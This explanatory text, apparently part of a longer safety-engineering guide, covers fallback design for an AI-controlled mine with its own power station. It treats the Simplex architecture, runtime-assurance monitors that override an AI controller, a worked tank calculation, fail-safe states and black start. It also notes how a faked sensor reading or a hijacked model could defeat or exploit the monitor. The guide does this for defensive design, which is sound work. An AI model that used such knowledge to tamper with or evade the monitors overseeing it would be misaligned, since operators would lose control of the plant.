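### A simple controller behind a capable one

A backup doesn't have to be as good as the controller it replaces. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. It works as follows:

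1. The capable controller, which may be an AI model, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the sensors and predicts what the command would do.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from the predicted condition, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the monitor hands control to the simple controller, which brings the plant back to safety.
5. The capable controller gets control back once the plant has a comfortable margin again.

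The recovery region is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the plant is still inside this region, because a controller that takes over too late may be unable to prevent an accident. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for methods that check a controller in operation and override it when necessary.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the AI model and the simple controller need not do the same job. The AI model might minimise fuel use across three generating units, while the simple controller only keeps them running at a fixed output. Engineers then have to prove the safety of the monitor and the simple controller, but not of the AI model.

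### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose an AI model fills a water tank at the example site's power station. The tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and overflows at 4 metres. With the inlet valve fully open, 0.1 cubic metres of water enters each second, so the level rises by 0.005 metres a second. The valve takes 30 seconds to close, the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the gauge can be wrong by 0.05 metres.

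The simple controller has one job, which is to close the valve. To find the reading at which it must take over, let H be the overflow height, r the fastest filling rate, T the time between checks, D the valve delay and e the gauge error. Then

switching level = H − r(T + D) − e = 4 − 0.005 × (10 + 30) − 0.05 = 3.75 metres

In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 3.75 metres when the water is at 3.80. The level rises to 3.85 before the next check and to 4.00 by the time the valve has closed, so the tank doesn't quite overflow. A real design would add some margin.

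The calculation assumes that water enters at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. If engineers could prove that the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, they could assume that only half as much water enters in those 30 seconds and raise the switching level to about 3.82 metres. The AI model could then use more of the tank. A cautious estimate of the recovery region is safe, but it makes the simple controller take over more often than necessary.

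The guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. If a worn valve takes 60 seconds to close, the water could reach 4.15 metres. If a contractor connects a second inlet pipe, closing the first valve no longer stops the tank from filling, so there may be no recovery region. If the gauge sticks at 3 metres, or an intruder fakes that reading, the monitor never switches. A separate float that closes a second valve would protect against this because it doesn't use the gauge.

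The AI model must also be unable to change the monitor's program or settings. Even with that protection, an intruder who takes over the model can repeatedly raise the water to the switching level. The tank stays safe, but the station may lose production each time the simple controller closes the valve.

### Simplex with AI controllers

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applied the idea to mobile robots following a path. The system could choose between several verified controllers depending on the circumstances, which enlarged the region where the unproven controller could stay in control. It kept the robots safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when the unproven controller was a machine-learning model trained to imitate examples.

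*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the approach to perception, the part of an autonomous system that interprets sensor data. This addresses a gap in the tank example, where the monitor uses the gauge reading without checking it.

Language models are harder to fit into this arrangement because their output may be a plan instead of a valve position. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents make proposals, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and validated conventional algorithms are the fallback. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between proposal and approval but states that it doesn't inherit the formal safety guarantees.

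Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar separation against replayed attack traffic in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*. Language-model agents proposed security measures for a network gateway, and a conventional program made the final choice from a catalogue of ten. None of the chosen combinations contained conflicting measures. This is mainly evidence that the conventional program enforced its own rules, and the guarantee depends on nobody having tampered with that program.

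A mine with its own power station is much more complex than a robot or a gateway. Calculating one recovery region for all the example site's equipment would be very hard, because it would have to include coal, electricity, air and water, which change on timescales from seconds to days. The owner could more realistically give each function its own monitor and simple controller.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to write procedures in advance for bypassing or replacing an AI system that fails. They also suggest that supply contracts let operators decide when to disable the system's features. Without that right, operators might not be permitted to switch to the fallback.

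### Which way each machine should fail

For a driverless haul truck, the safe state is usually stopped, with spring-applied brakes that engage when pressure or power fails. Other trucks must also stop or steer clear of it, as the collision with a parked truck at Christmas Creek showed.

A mine fan should keep running at its last speed if it loses its control signal. In a fire, however, moving air can feed the flames and spread smoke, so someone who knows about the fire should decide whether to change the airflow.

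A drainage pump should run as long as there is water to pump, but many pumps overheat if they run dry. A float switch near the top of the sump can start the pump and another near the bottom can stop it, without any signal from the central controller. Suppose water enters the mine's sump at 180 cubic metres an hour and the sump covers 200 square metres. With the pump off, the level would rise by 0.9 metres an hour. If the electrical equipment is 1.8 metres above the normal level, staff have two hours to restore pumping before the water reaches it.

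A generator is the hardest case because tripping it protects the machine from overspeed or a failed bearing but also cuts power to the fans. NRC notes that some components have more than one safe state, and that the rules for deciding between conflicting commands should cover all of them. At the example site, the turbine's own overspeed protection should override everything, because a wrecked turbine can't supply the fans either. After that, keeping the last unit running should take priority over any stop command from the centre.

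A watchdog timer can put equipment into its safe state automatically. The controller must reset the timer every few seconds, and if it doesn't, the timer applies a truck's brakes or leaves a fan running. This works when a program freezes, but not when a faulty or hijacked controller keeps resetting the timer while sending harmful commands.

### Sharing load without the centre

Besides holding their last set points, local controllers can share load among generators, commonly through *droop*, a rule that makes each machine run slightly slower as its load rises. Suppose each of the three units at the example site runs at 51.5 hertz (cycles per second) with no load and slows by 0.1 hertz per megawatt. At 15 MW each, they run at 50 hertz. If operators reduce the site's load from 45 MW to 36 MW, each unit settles at 12 MW and 50.3 hertz. The units do this without exchanging messages because their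 electrical connection forces them to run at the same frequency.

If one unit fails at the full 45 MW load, the other two reach their 20 MW limits and keep slowing down. A relay that disconnects 8 MW of conveyors at 49 hertz would leave 37 MW, or 18.5 MW for each unit, and the frequency would recover to about 49.65 hertz. The relay needs no central controller or AI model, and an intruder would need to reach the relay itself to stop it from working.

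Droop control can't determine when to bring in more coal or which unit needs maintenance, but it is enough to keep the lights on and the fans running while people work out what has gone wrong.

### Keeping people able to take over

People can serve as a diverse backup, but only for tasks they have time to do. The NRC accepts a manual action if operators can reach the equipment and an evaluation shows that the action is feasible and reliable in the time available. The hand controls should connect downstream of whatever may have failed. For example, a switch wired directly to a fan's breaker will still work after the PLC fails, unlike a button that sends its signal through the PLC.

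CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At a mine, those skills might include listening to a pump or feeling whether air is moving.

A yearly drill may be too rare. If five crews take turns running the example site, each would practise only once in five years, so the owner would need five drills a year for every crew to practise annually. A two-hour drill like the grid's would test the changeover, but it wouldn't reveal problems that appear later, such as a falling coal stock or having nobody to relieve a tired operator. The owner should also run the site for a full day without the central controller.

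A mistake during a drill could cause a real blackout, so the crew could begin with the load reduced to 20 MW, which any one of the three units can supply.

### Starting from a complete blackout

After a complete blackout, the example site needs a black start. A coal unit can't start on its own because its coal mills, water pumps and boiler fans need electricity first. FERC has approved a separate standard for how North American grid companies restore power this way.

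Suppose the owner of the example site installs 10 MW of diesel generators. They supply only the 8 MW of fans and pumps and the 2 MW that one generating unit needs to start. Compressed air starts the diesels when a relay detects a loss of voltage, and they have no network connection. At a typical 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, the fans and pumps alone would use 48,000 litres of fuel a day, so the diesels only provide time for repairs.

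Operators would first disconnect the rest of the site so that its motors don't all start at once. The diesels would power the fans, the pumps and one unit's machinery while that unit's boiler raised steam, which could take hours. Operators would then match the unit's frequency and timing to the diesels', connect it, and move the 8 MW of fans and pumps onto it. That load is just enough for the unit to run steadily. They would add the other units next and the conveyors last, one at a time, because large motors draw extra current when they start.

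The crew needs the instructions, breaker diagrams and emergency passwords on paper. It also needs battery-powered radios, since the ordinary telephones may depend on the power the crew is trying to restore.

### The example site's fallbacks

This table completes the design with a fallback for each function. The times assume that the failure begins during normal operation.

| Function | Safe state | Automatic fallback | What people do | Time before serious trouble |
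|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating units | Running, unless the machine is in danger | Droop shares the load | Two operators use the local panels | Seconds after a unit fails |
| Switchboard | Fans and pumps connected | Relays disconnect conveyors | One electrician works the breakers by hand | Seconds after a unit fails |
| Fans | Running | Last speed, with diesel power if the station fails | One person restarts a stopped fan | 15 minutes |
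| Pumps | Running while there is water | Float switches start and stop them | One person checks the sump | 2 hours |
| Conveyors | Stopped | Stop when the signal fails | A crew runs each belt locally | 2 days |
| Driverless trucks | Stopped with brakes on | Stop when the signal fails | Drivers bring coal in ordinary trucks | 2 days |

Automatic equipment has to handle anything that needs a response within seconds, and people can handle the rest as long as every shift has at least five with the right skills. The conveyor crew and truck drivers can come in later because the site has two days of coal in stock.

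### The chance of losing everything

Here "losing everything" means the fans and pumps have no power. In the earlier examples, one shared controller had a 0.1 chance a year of breaking down and stopping all three units. A well-guarded shared controller had a 0.01 chance of being compromised by an intruder.

With local control, a breakdown at the centre no longer stops the units by itself. If the centre has a 0.1 chance of breaking down each year, and local control fails to carry on in one breakdown out of 50, the chance of the units stopping this way is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year. The three unit controllers could also all fail, for which the earlier estimate was 0.006 a year, assuming 5 percent of failures are shared. The total chance of all three units stopping is then 0.008 a year.

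Now suppose the diesels fail to start one time in 50, and that 5 percent of blackouts have a cause that disables the diesels too, such as a flood. The chance of losing everything through breakdowns becomes

0.008 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.00055

If one in 20 intruders who take over the centre gets around the zones and stops every unit, the rate of such shutdowns is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year. The diesels reduce this rate in the same proportion.

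| Arrangement | Breakdowns, chance a year | Intruders, chance a year | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller, no fallback | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 years |
| Zones and local control | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 120 years |
| The same with diesels | 0.00055 | 0.00003 | 1,700 years |

All these rates are invented, so the comparison between rows means more than any single figure. The table also omits the risk of running out of coal, which would stop all three units however well the controllers worked.

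Most of the remaining danger comes from causes that could disable both the station and the diesels, so moving the diesels to higher ground might help more than buying another one. If nobody tested the diesels and they failed to start one time in five, the average time between losses would fall from 1,700 years to about 490. Connecting the diesels to the central controller would also remove much of their benefit. If an intruder who had stopped the generating units could always stop the diesels too, the average would fall to about 950 years.
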